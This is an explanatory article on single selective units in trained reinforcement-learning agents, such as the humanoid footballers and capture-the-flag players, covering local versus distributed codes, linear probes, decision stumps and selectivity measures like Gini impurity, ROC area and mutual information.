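# Single units that separate one behaviour in trained agents, and what they show about local and distributed representation

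## What is a selective unit, and when is a network's code local or distributed?

A unit is one artificial neuron in a neural network, and its activity is a number. A selective unit is one whose activity differs reliably depending on whether some condition holds. Researchers have found clear examples in networks that control game characters. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) reported one unit that separated shooting from not shooting, and another that separated lying on the ground from being upright. These findings bear on a question neuroscientists had already debated for decades, which is whether a network or a brain stores a thing in one place or as a pattern across many.

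### Agents and their hidden state

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and learns from reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a cycle in which the environment sends an observation, and the agent updates its internal state from its previous state, its last action and the new observation. A rule called the policy then turns the internal state into the next action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards. The footballers repeat this cycle every 30 milliseconds. Their observations are measurements of the body, the ball and the other players, and their actions are target positions for 56 joints.

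Training determines whether the agent keeps track of falls and where in its internal state it does so. Engineers specify neither, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

A single observation is often too little to act on, since the best action can depend on what happened a second ago. A recurrent network deals with this by carrying a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next, and computing each new list from the old list and the new observation. The footballers use a common type called an LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control what stays in the list. Strictly, an LSTM carries two lists of equal length: a cell state *c*, which stores values, and an output list *h*, which the rest of the network reads. Loosely, the two together are its hidden state. In the equations that *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural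 Networks* (2017) sets out, each entry changes at each step as follows:

new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × candidate

new *h* = *o* × new *c*

Many versions squash *c* into the range from −1 to 1 before the second multiplication. The network computes the candidate value and the three gates *f*, *i* and *o* from the previous *h* and the current input. Each gate lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the forget gate *f* can reset the stored value to zero, the input gate *i* admits or blocks new input, and the output gate *o* determines whether the stored value affects the cell's output.

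Suppose one entry records whether the player is down. At the step when the player falls, *f* is 0, *i* is 1 and the candidate is 1, so *c* becomes 1. While the player is down, *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, so *c* stays at 1 regardless of the other inputs. When the player gets up, both gates go to 0 and so does *c*. A trained network could work this neatly, but it need not. Each entry has its own gates, which is some reason to examine entries one at a time. But every gate depends on a weighted sum of all the entries of *h*, so the entries also affect each other.

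### Units, directions and selectivity

In a recurrent agent, a unit is one entry of the hidden state. A direction is a weighted sum of units, treated as a single quantity, and a unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adopts the view that a direction represents a concept and its coefficient gives the concept's intensity.

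Whether the agent is on the ground is a yes-or-no feature. The simulator supplies the true answer at every time step, so a researcher can compare it with the activity of any unit. If a unit's activity is between 0.6 and 0.9 whenever the agent is on the ground, and between −0.3 and 0.2 whenever it is off it, a threshold of 0.4 classifies every step correctly and the unit is perfectly selective for the feature. If the two ranges overlap, any threshold misclassifies some steps and the unit is less selective.

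Researchers measure selectivity in several ways. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied an index from neuroscience to image classifiers. The index is the difference between a unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most and its mean activity for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. They note that it is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit with a little information about every class scores low. Even a perfectly selective unit can carry other information. The activity of the unit in the example could vary between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on which leg is underneath, and the threshold would not show this.

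Selectivity also depends on the direction along which activity is measured. Let *g* be 1 when the agent is on the ground and *b* be 1 when the ball is near, and suppose two units hold (*g* + *b*)/√2 and (*g* − *b*)/√2. The first unit has the same activity for "down, ball far" as for "up, ball near", and the second has the same activity for "down, ball near" as for "up, ball far", so neither separates falls from non-falls. But adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives exactly *g*, so a direction that combines both units separates them perfectly. The survey notes that, in general, rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions makes single units respond to several features while the directions stay perpendicular.

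### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Selectivity describes one unit across many moments, whereas a code is the rule that links each thing a network represents to a pattern of activity across all its units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the classic definitions of local and distributed representation. A local representation gives each thing its own unit, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units for each thing, so that each unit takes part in representing many things.

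If exactly one of four behaviours is going on at any moment and each unit is either on (1) or off (0), four units can code the behaviours locally, one unit per behaviour. Two units are enough if each behaviour has its own on-off pattern.

| Behaviour | Local code (units A, B, C, D) | Distributed code (units P, Q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Dribbling | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |
| Shooting | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 |
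| On the ground | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 |

With *n* binary units, a local code can represent *n* things and a distributed code up to 2^*n*. For 20 units, that is 20 against 1,048,576. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares a computer keyboard, which has one key per character, with the binary ASCII code for the same characters. A local unit also conveys little information when the thing it stands for is rare. By the standard formula for information, a binary unit that is on half the time conveys 1 bit per time step, while one that is on for 1% of steps conveys about 0.08 bits.

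The distributed code has extra capacity, but it is harder to read. In the local code, D alone shows whether the player is on the ground. In the distributed code, a reader has to check both P and Q, because P is also on during shooting and Q is also on during dribbling. P alone is still a decent detector of falls, since it is on during every fall and only one of the three other behaviours. If the four behaviours are equally common, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of true cases and the share of false cases it gets right) is 83%. A unit from a textbook distributed code can therefore look rather selective, so a score in the eighties is poor evidence that a code is local.

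Reading along a direction can identify a player on the ground, because P + Q exceeds 1.5 only in that case. But no direction separates the two behaviours in which the player is working the ball, dribbling (0 1) and shooting (1 0), from running and lying on the ground. Whatever weights one gives P and Q, the weighted sums for dribbling and shooting add up to the same total as those for running and lying on the ground, so the first two cannot both lie above a threshold while the other two both lie below it. In the local code, B + C is enough to make the distinction. Földiák makes the general point that a single layer of weights often cannot compute the mapping from a dense pattern to an output. Combining dense patterns can also produce the pattern for something that isn't present. Switching on the patterns for dribbling and shooting together gives 1 1, which represents a player on the ground.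 Földiák calls such false items "ghost" items.

Distributed codes have a reputation for surviving damage, but the two-unit code in the example cannot, because its four behaviours use all four available patterns. If Q sticks at 0, dribbling has the same pattern as running, and lying on the ground has the same pattern as shooting, so no reader can tell them apart. Adding a third unit and using only the patterns 000, 011, 101 and 110 leaves four patterns spare. Any one unit can then fail, and the remaining two still differ for all four behaviours. Large distributed codes are robust because they have a great many spare patterns. In the local code, losing D removes the direct signal for one behaviour and doesn't affect the other three. A single duplicate makes such a loss much less likely. Földiák calculates that two copies of a unit with 99% reliability, failing independently, give 99.99%.

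Sparse codes sit between the extremes. Each thing activates a small share of the units, and different things activate different sets, which may overlap. If 3 units out of 20 are on at a time, there are 1,140 possible patterns, far more than 20 and far fewer than a million. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, regard this as a favourable compromise, with enough capacity, less interference between items, and patterns that a single layer can more often decode. Hinton and colleagues point out that when similar things have similar patterns, whatever the network learns about one automatically carries over to the other. This doesn't happen in a strictly local code, because the patterns don't overlap.

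A code made up of selective units is not necessarily sparse. If a hundred units all copy the same on-the-ground signal, each is perfectly selective and, when falls are rare, silent most of the time, but all hundred are on at the moment of a fall. Földiák and Endres use perfectly correlated units to make the same point, and they distinguish selectivity (one unit over many patterns) from sparseness (many units in one pattern).

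Whether a code counts as local also depends on which items it is supposed to represent. P is a poor unit for "on the ground" but a perfect one for "shooting or on the ground". That is an odd category, but a trained network's categories need not match English words. A hidden state could represent falls with one unit and the ball's position with a pattern over fifty, so it is better to ask whether the code for a feature is local or distributed than to ask this about a whole network. The counts of *n* and 2^*n* are idealisations, because LSTM units take graded values. In principle, a single unit could code all four behaviours as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

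### Carrying information, and being used

A selective unit carries information about a behaviour. This doesn't imply that the information is found only in that unit, or that the network uses the unit to produce the behaviour, though people often confuse these claims. For example, a threshold on a unit's activation that separates falls from non-falls shows only that the unit carries information about falls.

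The claim that information is found only in one unit is very strong. It fails for the hundred copies, and even for the local code in the table, because exactly one behaviour is going on at a time. If A, B and C are all off, the player must be on the ground, so a researcher can tell this without looking at D. To support the claim, a researcher has to search all the other units, including combinations of units that are individually uninformative. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a case from the prefrontal cortex, where analysts could still read task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.

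An LSTM can hold information without acting on it. If a unit's cell state records a fall while its output gate is at 0, its entry in *h* is also 0, and the record affects nothing downstream until the gate opens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) tested whether readable information affects the answer of a network that counts objects in images. The network has 12 layers, and in each layer every patch of the image has its own list of activities. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activities with ones from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the classifier read the count poorly, but replacing the activities of one object's patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. How well a classifier can read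 the count from a set of activities therefore does not establish whether those activities influence the answer. Huang and Chang replaced whole lists of activities, so their experiments do not show whether this also holds for single units.

The evidence on single units is mixed. Morcos and colleagues silenced units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, and found that highly selective units were crucial for recognising specific classes. The objection is a good one, because in a task with 1,000 equally common classes, if silencing a unit eliminated recognition of one class and did no other harm, overall accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the review *Analyzing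 biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes only a weak relation between selectivity and the worst damage to any one class, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

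## What was found inside the agents that play football and capture the flag?

The question about single units in trained agents comes from two DeepMind studies. In 2018, a DeepMind team trained agents to play capture the flag in a video game and found units that tracked who was holding the flags. Liu and colleagues then applied much the same analysis to the humanoid footballers, first in a 2021 preprint and then in *Science Robotics* in August 2022. The football study is easier to start with because it also measured how well a classifier performs when given only the agent's inputs.

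### How the footballers learned

The players learned in three stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained networks to imitate about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of people playing football, then compressed the results into one low-level controller. At each time step, the controller takes the current measurements of the body and 60 numbers called a motor intention, and outputs targets for the joints. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* reports that an earlier humanoid, which had to learn movement from scratch, began by twitching at random and quickly falling over, and that the movements it eventually learned looked unnatural.

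In the second stage, separate networks were trained on four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant spot. In the third, populations of 16 players learned the full two-against-two game over 80 billion simulation steps, which took six weeks. The controller stayed fixed, while each player's own network, including its LSTM, learned which motor intentions to send to it. Training also penalised behaviour that resembled none of the four drills, so the drills shaped how the players moved even though the drill networks were not part of the players' own networks.

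This history bears on both units that Liu and colleagues later found. Shooting was a separate drill, so training favoured a distinct shooting mode. In an hour of recorded play, the players' choices around each left-foot kick shifted from the "follow" drill towards the three drills that involve the ball. A unit that separates shooting is less surprising in such a player than in one that had learned from goals alone. The low-level controller gets body measurements directly, bypassing the LSTM, so the joints could respond to a fall even if the LSTM held no record of it.

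### What classifiers could read from the players

To find out what the LSTM state contained, Liu and colleagues labelled recorded games with 44 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent was on the ground, whether it was shooting, and whether a teammate was closest to the ball. For each feature, they trained three classifiers on 500,000 time steps from 512 games. The first was a linear classifier on the raw observations, with five consecutive observations joined together so that it could estimate velocities. The other two used the LSTM state; one was linear, and the other was a small multilayer network, which can also detect patterns that a linear classifier would miss. They scored all three by balanced accuracy on time steps held back from training, so guessing would score 0.5, and repeated the procedure with five random splits of the data.

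| Feature | Linear, raw observations | Linear, LSTM state | Multilayer, LSTM state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Agent closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Teammate on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If a linear classifier does better on the LSTM state than on the raw observations, the network has made the feature easier to read. This happened for 36 of the 39 features in the full table of scores. Two of the three exceptions are falls by other players. The classifier can detect an opponent's fall fairly well from the observations, but much less well from the LSTM state. Liu and colleagues suggest that such features may matter less to the agent's behaviour.

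The raw-observation scores are a lower bound on what the input contains. Liu and colleagues ran no multilayer classifier on the raw observations, and a linear one misses anything that depends on combinations of measurements. The rise from 0.65 to 0.88 for "closest to the ball" therefore means that the information became easier to extract, though it may already have been in the input.

The gap between the linear and multilayer classifiers on the LSTM state shows how much information a weighted sum misses. It misses almost nothing for falls and shooting, where the two classifiers did not differ significantly (p = 0.90 for falls and 0.09 for shooting). Both did poorly on dribbling, where the linear classifier scored 0.65 and the multilayer one 0.74. Yet dribbling and shooting formed separate clusters when Liu and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a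 plane and keeps similar lists close together. So the LSTM state distinguishes dribbling from shooting quite well, but dribbling from everything else poorly.

### One unit for shooting and one for being on the ground

The classifiers in the table could use every entry of the LSTM state, but Liu and colleagues also examined the entries one at a time. Several of these units, including the shooting unit and the on-the-ground unit, discriminated sharply between game situations. They wrote that a simple threshold on such a unit gives accurate information about the state of the game. They inferred that information about some features "is localized", and compared this with the sparse codes that neuroscientists had reported in monkey and human brains.

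The table gives a rough ceiling for these units. A threshold on one unit is a linear classifier with a single nonzero weight, so it should not do much better than the best linear classifier on the whole state, which scores about 0.99 for falls and 0.93 for shooting. Even a good shooting unit is therefore very unlikely to be perfect.

The feature is localized here only in the weak sense that one unit is enough to read it fairly well. Liu and colleagues did not report a classifier trained on the LSTM state without that unit, so the other units may hold the information too.

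The two features differ in how much computation they require from the network. A player's observations include its body orientation and joint angles, and from these alone a linear classifier detects falls with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. Adding the LSTM state raises the accuracy by one percentage point. The on-the-ground unit, one entry of the LSTM, may therefore do little more than pass on information that is already readable in the observations.

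Shooting is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues describe shooting and dribbling as kicks with different consequences, and no single measurement in the observations marks a kick as a shot. The linear score rises from 0.81 on the observations to 0.93 on the LSTM state. Part of the gain may arise simply because the policy uses the LSTM state to choose the next movement, so the state before a hard kick at goal has to differ from the state before a gentle touch. The observations describe the body and the ball, but not the movement that the agent is about to make.

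This makes the shooting unit the better candidate for a unit that helps to produce a behaviour. But a unit that only detected the ball flying towards the goal would also separate shooting from not shooting. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would need to change the unit and watch how the player behaves.

Liu and colleagues ran no such experiment. Their "ablation study" removed parts of the training scheme, such as the drills or some of the rewards, but did not alter the trained players' units. In "counterfactual" tests, they moved the ball or another player to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. These tests show which objects affect the agent's behaviour, but they don't measure the effect of any unit. The closest evidence linking the LSTM state to play is a correlation. Players tended to have higher Elo ratings, a measure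 of skill borrowed from chess, when a linear classifier could better predict future features from their states. Better players could have more informative states for many reasons, and the correlation concerns whole states rather than single units.

### The agent that plays capture the flag

The method came from Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on a modified version of Quake III Arena in which two teams play for five minutes. A player scores by carrying the opposing team's flag home, provided its own team's flag is safe at its base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying, which becomes "stray", and returns to its base after a delay. The map changes with every game, so memorising a layout doesn't help.

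The footballers get measured positions and angles, whereas the capture-the-flag agent has to work out where everything is from an image of 84 by 84 pixels, which it gets 15 times a second. It has two LSTMs, a fast one that updates at every step and a slow one that updates once every several steps. A unit here is an entry in the hidden state of either LSTM. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together over about 450,000 games. Each agent had its own reward values for 13 game events, such as a teammate picking up a flag, and an evolutionary procedure adjusted these values to increase the chance of winning. In a tournament with 40 human participants, teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents.

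To examine what the agent's hidden state contained, the team wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This gave 200 features. They trained a linear classifier for each feature on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on games not used in training. They scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 50% on both this measure and the balanced accuracy used in the football study, but the two are not otherwise comparable.

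The classifier scored 91% on "both flags are stray" for the full agent and 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. Features about the past were particularly easy to read from the full agent's state. Information about the agent's own base became readable early in the agent's training, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by information about tagging and the teammate's situation.

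Some of these features had their own unit. The best-known example was active "if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag". That wording is slightly too strong, because a unit qualified if a threshold classified more than 97% of time steps correctly. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account for general readers that accompanied publication in *Science*, also describes a unit that becomes active when the opponents take the agent's flag, and illustrates one for when the agent is waiting to re-enter the game. The preprint compares such units to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person or thing.

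These flag units raise the same doubt as the footballers' on-the-ground unit, because the game displays each flag's status on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues checked which pixels most affected a unit that tracked whether an opponent was holding a flag. At first, the unit was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. Four steps later, after someone had tagged the carrier and the flag had returned to its base, it was most sensitive to the on-screen information. So the unit relied at least partly on the displayed flag status.

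The reward input offers another possible shortcut. The fast LSTM receives the agent's last reward, and a teammate's pick-up earns a reward, so the network gets a brief signal when the teammate takes the flag. An LSTM entry could switch on at that signal and hold its value until the carry ends, much as the entry in the earlier worked example records a fall. This would still be useful to learn, since the signal lasts one step and the carry lasts many, but it would be easier than recognising from the scene that a teammate has the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues compared the trained agent with an untrained copy of its network, not with a classifier on the raw pixels, so it is hard to say how much processing the trained network did to compute these features.

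### From many units to one

Jaderberg and colleagues report that the single units appeared after the agent already had the knowledge they represent. After about 45,000 games, this knowledge was in distributed form. By about 200,000 games, one highly discriminating unit represented it. Part of the network's representation had apparently changed from distributed to local, although the training objective did not require this.

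The change could have happened in several ways. In the earlier example, two units each mix "on the ground" with "ball near", so a linear classifier can read falls only by combining them. If training gradually rotated the pair until one unit carried only falls, the classifier's score would stay the same throughout and a selective unit would seem to appear suddenly, but the code would really have changed. Alternatively, one unit may have acquired a clean copy of the signal while the others kept theirs.

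A third explanation is that the criterion has a sharp cut-off, so a unit that improved steadily from 90% to 98% would count as absent and then as present. A new unit could also have arrived by copying if the team followed one place in the population rather than one line of descent, because weaker agents regularly copied the networks of stronger ones. The reported results are compatible with all of these explanations.

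In the training curve that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2019, the agent passed the average human player at around 100,000 games and strong human players at around 180,000, shortly before the time given for the single unit. This timing doesn't establish a link between the shift and skill, because the agent's rewards and habits were changing too. The most obvious use for a "teammate has the flag" unit is in following a teammate who is carrying the flag. This behaviour became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared as the agents took to guarding their own base, so if the unit had a use late in training, it was probably a different one.

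### Fewer selective units in a simpler agent

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained versions of the agent that each lacked part of the full design. One version learned by self-play and earned a fixed number of points for each event. It had two highly selective units, while the full agent had four. Its states also formed less coherent clusters on a t-SNE map than the full agent's, especially for flag possession.

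The comparison does not show which part of the design was responsible. The simpler agent differs from the full one in at least three ways: it played only against copies of itself, its rewards did not evolve, and it had one LSTM instead of two. It was also a weaker player. Comparing selective units across all the versions would have been more informative, because some differed from the full agent in fewer ways. One had the population and the evolving rewards but not the two timescales. A difference of two units is also small, especially since an agent with two LSTMs may have more units to search.

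The difference in rewards, in particular, could account for much of the difference in flag-related units without any special role for the architecture. Under the simpler agent's fixed scheme, a flag pick-up by a teammate or an opponent was worth 0 points. In the full agent, both events initially had nonzero rewards, positive for a teammate's pick-up and negative for an opponent's. The full agent therefore had a direct incentive to keep track of the flags, as well as the one-step signal described above, while the simpler agent had neither at those moments. Retraining the simpler agent with nonzero rewards for the two events would be an easy way to test this explanation.

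As in the football study, no experiment altered a unit. Jaderberg and colleagues did interfere with the trained agents' outputs, discarding some of their tag actions to bring their accuracy down to human levels, and the agents still won most of their games. The pixel analysis traced influence from the image to a unit, but nobody traced it from the unit to the agent's actions, for instance by switching off the "teammate has the flag" unit while a teammate was carrying the flag to see whether the agent would play differently.

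## How do researchers find the unit that best separates a behaviour?

Jaderberg and colleagues found the flag units in the capture-the-flag agent by exhaustive search. For each feature, they compared every entry of the hidden state with the true state of the game and kept the entry that matched best. The same search works on any trained network whose activity a researcher can record. The result depends heavily on which moments the researcher records and how they score each unit.

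### From recorded games to a test set

After training, the agent plays with its weights fixed while the researcher saves the activity of each unit and the true state of the game at every time step. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against Bot 3, a scripted opponent built into Quake III Arena, at the middle of five skill levels. Each game lasts 4,500 steps, so the recording is a table of 450,000 rows with one column per unit.

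The game engine's labels add one column per feature, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A person still has to define each feature. "On the ground" might mean that the torso touches the pitch, or that any body part other than the feet does. A unit that matches one definition perfectly will make errors on the other.

Researchers need to choose the false cases as carefully as the true ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which searched language models in this way, gives the example of looking for a unit that responds to politicians. If the false cases are random words, a unit that responds to people in general will look just as good, and if they are all names of other people, so will a unit that responds to anything political. Likewise, if the footballer is running steadily in every upright moment of a recording, researchers cannot tell whether a unit responds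 to being on the ground or to losing balance.

The researcher then chooses the unit on one part of the recording and measures its accuracy on the rest. Each episode has to go entirely into one part or the other. The capture-the-flag agent acts 15 times a second, so a situation that lasts two seconds fills 30 nearly identical rows, and a random split by row would put near-copies of the same moment in both parts. Jaderberg and colleagues split by episode when they tested their linear classifiers, using three groups of games that each served once as the test set. For single units, they appear to have measured accuracy on the same 100 games that they used to choose the unit. Reusing the games matters less here than it would for a large classifier, because the search chooses only a unit and a threshold, but testing on new games would have been an easy safeguard.

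### One unit and one threshold

To choose the unit, Jaderberg and colleagues fitted a decision stump, which is a decision tree of depth 1. A decision tree classifies a case using a series of yes-or-no tests. A stump uses only one, which here is whether a particular unit's activity is above a particular threshold.

For each unit, the fitting algorithm sorts the recorded values and tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values. Each threshold divides the time steps into two groups, and a good threshold leaves each group with nearly uniform labels. The algorithm measures this by Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of steps in the group on which the feature is true. This is the probability that two steps drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 for a uniform group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The algorithm averages the impurity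 of the two groups, weighted by their size, and keeps the unit and threshold with the lowest average.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the agent is on the ground in 250 of them. Before any split, the impurity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. One unit is above its threshold in 240 of the 250 steps on the ground and in 15 of the other 750.

| Unit's activity | On the ground | Not on the ground | Total | Gini impurity |
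| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above threshold | 240 | 15 | 255 | 0.111 |
| Below threshold | 10 | 735 | 745 | 0.026 |

The weighted average impurity is 0.255 × 0.111 + 0.745 × 0.026, or about 0.048, so the split removes nearly nine-tenths of the impurity. The stump classifies 240 + 735 = 975 steps correctly, an accuracy of 97.5%. It is right on 96% of the true cases and 98% of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.97.

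This unit would pass the capture-the-flag test, which counts a unit as "distinctly selective" if its stump classifies more than 97% of the 450,000 steps correctly. That allows just under 13,500 errors, or about nine seconds in each five-minute game. How strict the test is depends on the feature. If a feature is true less than 3% of the time, a stump that always outputs "no" would pass.

The stump also returns only the best unit for each feature, so a second unit that carried the same signal almost as well would not appear in the results. The counts of highly selective units, four in the full agent and two in the simpler agent, are therefore minimums.

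Which unit comes out best can depend on the score. A second unit might be above its threshold in 225 of the 250 steps on the ground and at no other time. It also makes 25 errors, so its accuracy is the same, and its Gini impurity is almost the same (0.0484 against 0.0480). But its balanced accuracy is lower, at 0.95, because all its errors are in the rarer class. The first unit is therefore better for catching falls, while the second is better for avoiding false alarms.

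### Scores that use the size of the activity

A stump uses only whether a unit's activity is above or below the threshold, while other measures use the activity values themselves. In the table below, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are a unit's mean activity when the feature is true and when it is false, and *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the corresponding variances. The last column gives each measure's score for the unit from the worked example, assuming its activity is always 1 when above the threshold and 0 when below it.

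| Measure | Formula | Score of an uninformative unit | Worked example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of class means | *m*₁ − *m*₀ | 0 | 0.94 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Share of true–false pairs in which the true step has the higher activity, with ties counting half | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Fisher ratio | (*m*₁ − *m*₀)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₀) | 0 | 15.2 |
| Discrimination index | (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*m*₁ + *m*₀) | 0 | 0.96 |
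| Regression slope | Covariance of activity and feature / variance of feature | 0 | 0.94 |
| Mutual information | Uncertainty about the feature − uncertainty that remains once the activity is known | 0 | 0.65 bits out of a possible 0.81 |

The ROC curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from the highest activity to the lowest. The area under the curve summarises all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common a feature is, so it suits comparisons between features. A unit whose activity drops during the behaviour scores close to 0, which is as informative as a score close to 1.

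The Fisher ratio divides by the spread of the activity, so a noisy unit with a large average difference doesn't necessarily rank first. The ratio has no upper limit, and the accuracy it corresponds to depends on how the activity is distributed. If the activity is bell-shaped with equal spread in both conditions, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 74% at the best threshold, and a ratio of about 7 corresponds to 97%. The unit in the worked example also has a balanced accuracy of 97%, but its ratio is 15.2 because its activity takes only two values.

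The discrimination index comes from neuroscience and has the same form as the index that Morcos and colleagues applied to image classifiers. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, used it on an agent with 380 LSTM units in a simulated T-shaped maze. Halfway up the stem of the T, a tone signals which way to turn at the top. They calculated two indices for each unit, one comparing right-turn trips with left-turn trips and the other comparing the place where the tone sounds with the place where the agent chooses. More units were strongly selective for the phase of the task than for the direction of the turn, as researchers had found in the hippocampus of rats.

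However, the two indices are not quite comparable. The tone and the choice happen at different places, with different walls in view, so a unit that only tracks position would get a high index for task phase. The index for turns averages activity over the whole stretch between the two places, which dilutes a brief response. The index also suits firing rates better than LSTM units, because LSTM activity can be negative and firing rates cannot. If an LSTM unit's two means are 0.5 and −0.4, the index is 0.9/0.1 = 9, on a scale that should stop at 1. Shifting the activity so that it is never negative avoids this, but the size of the shift then affects the index.

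A regression slope is useful when the feature comes in degrees. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1, the slope equals the difference between the two class means. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The strength of the motion varied from 0% (every dot jumped at random) to 100% (all dots moved together). For each of an agent's 128 LSTM units, they fitted a line relating motion strength to the change in activity just after the motion began, once for leftward and once for rightward motion. They called a unit selective for a direction if the slope for that direction was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

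By this standard, 66.0% of the LSTM units were selective for both directions, 3.6% for left only and 3.3% for right only, averaged over ten agents. The standard is much weaker than the 97% rule behind the four units in the capture-the-flag agent. A significant slope shows that activity changes with the feature on average, while the 97% rule requires a nearly correct answer at every step. The 66% also includes units that respond the same way to stronger motion in either direction, so their activity does not distinguish left from right.

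### Measuring whether a unit specialises

Mutual information makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between a unit's activity and a behaviour. For example, a unit's activity might be 0.5 whenever the agent is on the ground and otherwise switch between 0 and 1, spending equal time at each. Its mean activity is the same in both cases, its area under the ROC curve is 0.5, and no single threshold separates the two. But its activity is 0.5 only when the agent is on the ground, so its mutual information with that condition is as high as it can be. However, a later layer could not detect the condition by simply weighting this unit's activity, so a high score doesn't mean that later layers can easily use the information.

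None of the scores so far check whether a unit also responds to other things. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) introduces two scores to test this, saliency and selectivity, and applies them to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The network predicted four things about emergency patients, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours, and the concepts its units were tested for were diagnostic codes. TabPFN has 12 layers of 192 units, or 2,304 units in all.

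For each pair of a unit and a concept, they computed the share of all units whose mutual information with the concept was at least as high. Their saliency score, the surprisal, is the negative logarithm of this share:

surprisal = −log(share of units that do at least as well)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of the unit's surprisals for all concepts

A unit that ranks near the top for one concept and near the bottom for all others has a selectivity close to 1.

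The surprisal depends only on a unit's rank, so the best of 2,304 units always scores log 2,304 = 7.74, even if it is a poor detector and the others are worse. For each task, Knauer and Rodner picked the unit-concept pair with the best combination of selectivity and surprisal. On one task, the chosen unit had the maximum surprisal for transport accidents, but its selectivity was only 0.30 and the result was far from significant. The most selective of the four pairs linked a unit in the last layer to congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73 and a surprisal of 6.13, which means the unit ranked only fifth for that concept. The chosen pairs were statistically significant on two of the four tasks, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found a unit that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

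Their significance test assumed that the scores for different concepts are independent. This is doubtful for diagnostic codes because they form a hierarchy. Cardiogenic shock, for example, is a kind of shock, which belongs to "signs and symptoms". For *ConceptTracer*, an interactive tool for this kind of search, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced both the test and the saliency score. They defined saliency as the mutual information itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and selectivity as a concept's share of the unit's total saliency. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the patients' labels many times, keeping each patient's set of labels together to preserve the hierarchy. In a newer version of TabPFN, fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective.

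Selectivity defined as a share depends on the list of concepts. A unit equally informative about 24 broad codes has a selectivity of 4.2% for each, while one equally informative about 354 narrow codes has 0.3%. Knauer and colleagues did find two separate clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad codes. Likewise, if a researcher added "lying face down" and "head below knee height" to the list of features for the footballers, the selectivity of the on-the-ground unit would fall although nothing in the network had changed. Researchers can therefore compare selectivity scores only between units scored against the same list.

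### Letting the search use several units

When no unit does well alone, a few together may. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every unit, which makes it hard to see which ones matter. Adding an L1 penalty to its training removes most of them. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × sum of the absolute values of the weights

where the researcher sets λ. Each bit of weight costs the same amount, even when the weight is already tiny, so a unit that doesn't reduce the error enough to cover the cost ends up with a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units.

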